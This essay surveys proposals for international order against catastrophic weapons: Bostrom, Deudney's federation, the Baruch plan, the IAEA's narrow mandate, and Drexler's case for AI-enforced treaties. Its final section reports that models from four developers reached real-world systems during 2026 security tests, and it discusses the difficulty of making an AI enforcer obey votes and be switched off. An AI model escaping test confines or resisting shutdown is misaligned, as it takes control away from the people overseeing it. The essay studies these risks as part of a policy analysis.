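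Bostrom's argument supports surveillance and policing only to suppress acts that "a very large supermajority" strongly condemns. It supports power over states only to settle disputes between them that could end in devastation, such as an arms race in weapons of mass destruction. It wouldn't justify a general-purpose world government, banning a religion, or making every community adopt the same economy.

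Nearly everyone condemns releasing a deadly pathogen, but many people approve of growing one to develop a vaccine, and many want to build more powerful AI. An authority that could act only against universally condemned acts might have to wait until someone released the pathogen. Widespread condemnation is also a poor guide by itself, since 99 percent of people might despise a harmless sect. A pluralist order would therefore have to limit enforcement to acts that could plausibly contribute to devastation, and decide in advance which preparations count.

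### Deudney's federation

In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that security now requires a world government based on mutual restraint, and that political liberty can't survive without new kinds of global union. He uses the term "negarchy" for an order that rests mainly on restraints its members place on one another, and contrasts it with anarchy and hierarchy. A Carnegie Council review of the book defines anarchy as the absence of authoritative order and hierarchy as order through subordination.

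The theory holds that political units tend to grow as weapons improve and reach farther, because living without a common government becomes too dangerous when people in neighboring territories can easily destroy one another. In Craig's summary, industrial warfare overwhelmed states the size of France or Germany and left continental powers like the United States and the Soviet Union dominant. Nuclear missiles can destroy even a continental power, so no state can now protect its people on its own.

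Hierarchy becomes more dangerous for the same reason. A government with more destructive weapons can do more harm to its own subjects, and if it rules the whole world, they have nowhere to flee. Deudney therefore wants strong arms control institutions that bind every member but divide power so that no one can use the institutions to rule the rest. He also thinks a world federation could be less oppressive than an ordinary state. It would have no foreign enemies, so its members could deny it the large army that a government might turn on its own people.

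Deudney's historical model is the American union from 1787 to 1861, in which the federal government had no monopoly on legitimate force and the states were not fully sovereign. That union ended in a civil war that killed about 2 percent of Americans. The country survived because the two sides fought with rifles and cannons, but a federation whose members had contagious pathogens might not survive such a war.

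Cheap weapons also weaken the claim that a world federation would have no enemies. The federation would still contain Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and its leaders could use that threat to justify a permanent security force, much as governments now use foreign threats.

Craig doubts that great powers would join such a federation. In early 1946, American officials drew up a plan for a United Nations agency to take over atomic materials, facilities and know-how. The United States would hand over its own gradually and keep its bombs until the agency had finished its work. After news broke of Soviet atomic spying, President Truman gave the negotiations to the financier Bernard Baruch. Under Baruch's stricter terms, the United States would share nothing until a full inspection system was in place, and no country could veto punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union already had a secret atomic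 project, so accepting the plan would have exposed it to immediate punishment. The Soviet Union abstained in the final vote, and the plan was never carried out.

Neither side would disarm unless it was certain the other had. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a 99 percent guarantee against cheating was not enough. If inspectors were 99 percent sure about each of today's nine nuclear states, there would still be about a 9 percent chance that at least one had hidden a weapon. Only the United States could have staffed the agency and backed it with force, so Stalin saw the plan as disguised American rule. Craig expects Russia and China to see a liberal federation the same way today.

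He concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on war-making weapons can end the danger of nuclear war. The great powers would have to create it by compromise, including with illiberal governments, and then find ways to keep it from becoming a tyranny. This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a world state could seize the bombs and guard the enrichment plants. It could not seize every pathogen that someone might grow at home without watching every home.

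A federation does best on the second test. Its members would keep control of everything outside the agreed limits and vote on the limits themselves. It could probably pass the first test for weapons that need large facilities, and new inspection methods can give members more assurance than anyone could offer Stalin. It is less suited to a weapon that someone could use within hours. Members could reduce the delay by agreeing beforehand that inspectors may close a suspicious site for a few days, and that any further force requires a vote.

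### Narrow mandates and the nuclear inspectors

The blog post *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues that the more urgently people want a central authority to deal with a danger, the fewer other tasks they should give it. Its main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tries to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and helps countries use nuclear power peacefully. The author expects that if activists tried to use the agency to promote feminism in Iran, the country would acquire nuclear weapons without becoming feminist.

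The author cites the American federal government as a warning, since it began mainly with shared defense and economic integration and took on many more tasks during the Great Depression. Whether an enforcer with a narrow mandate would keep to it remains unresolved.

The post also proposes a test of sincerity. Anyone who wants a global treaty on AI or carbon should be willing to abolish some other central agency, such as the one that pays American pensions. If they aren't willing, the post argues, the danger can't be very urgent. The test shows how much people will give up, but that doesn't determine how dangerous a threat such as a pathogen is.

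The author calls the IAEA "decently successful" and attributes this to its narrow mandate, but its record is mixed. In 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, and the agency's inspectors confirmed that the program had ended. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program, partly at a site the agency had visited regularly. In 1992 they found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, later expelled the inspectors, and tested a bomb in 2006.

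The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's violation, and it could not stop North Korea's after finding evidence of it. The agency has no forces of its own and can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of five nuclear powers can veto a response. Those five don't have to accept full inspections themselves. The agency's narrow mandate is also only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. The difficulty of making bomb material and American promises to defend allies such as Japan and Germany also matter a great deal.

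After the failure in Iraq, the agency kept the same purpose but sought wider access to sites and information in states that would agree to it. A narrow mandate therefore limits what an enforcer may demand, but not necessarily how much it must inspect.

The variety of countries that admit IAEA inspectors is the best evidence that the agency's enforcement is compatible with pluralism. Inspectors work in monarchies, communist states, democracies and Iran's theocracy, and none of these has to change its form of government to comply. Alexander's UniGov, by contrast, also collects taxes and requires classes for children, which would make it much harder for very different communities to accept.

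### AI systems that carry out a treaty

An AI enforcer might combine a dominant power's speed with a federation's narrow rules. It could compare data center records with what operators declared, detect a forbidden training run and cut off the electricity before a human committee could meet. But rival powers would first have to agree to a treaty creating it.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argues that AI could give rival parties a strong reason to cooperate. "Paretotopia" is his name for a range of futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. In his example, two parties each hold half of a stock of resources. While the stock is fixed, one can gain only at the other's expense. If the stock grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other ends up much poorer than before. If the stock grows a thousandfold, even a party left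 with 10 percent has 200 times as much as it started with.

Drexler assumes that the benefit of wealth rises roughly with its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Suppose each party starts with half. One can accept half of the larger stock, or try to seize all of it and end up with only its original holdings if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if:

chance of success > ln(growth)/ln(2 × growth)

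With growth of 50 percent, a 37 percent chance of success is enough to justify fighting. With thousandfold growth, the chance has to exceed 91 percent, because seizing everything adds only one doubling to the ten that each party would get by sharing. The case for fighting would be even weaker if failure could also destroy what a party already had.

Drexler adds that AI could help build defenses that don't threaten anyone, which would remove one cause of arms races. AI could also make it possible to carry out agreements that are unworkable today. He wants experts from rival countries to draft such agreements informally in advance, so that governments have something to adopt when AI suddenly makes their old assumptions obsolete.

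Whether a party would accept the treaty in return for a share of future wealth depends on what it values. A ruler who wants to be richer than his rivals, or to command them, gains nothing from growth that leaves his share unchanged. The parties also have to believe that the wealth will come and that they will get their share. People who want to destroy civilization have no interest in sharing its wealth, so the treaty would have to rely on enforcement alone to protect against them.

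Drexler doesn't describe how an AI enforcer would work, but his view of AI suggests a design. He sees advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a limited task with limited time and resources. Separate systems could check shipments, inspect records and authorize a shutdown, so none of them would need general power over communities. Rival members could each supply a system and require several to agree before acting. This would protect against independent errors, but not against a flaw they all shared.

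On the first test, a reliable AI enforcer could do better than a slow federation against fast-moving threats, if it could detect them. Nobody has shown how to make one reliable enough. Models from four leading developers reached real-world systems during security tests in 2026, so giving an AI enforcer control over every community's electricity would be reckless.

The second test depends largely on who can change the treaty. If a few great powers can rewrite the AI's instructions, communities are no freer than if those powers ruled them directly. If nobody can, a mistaken or outdated limit could bind every later generation. Requiring a large majority of communities to approve any change would avoid both extremes, but members would need a way to make the AI obey the vote and to switch it off if it didn't.
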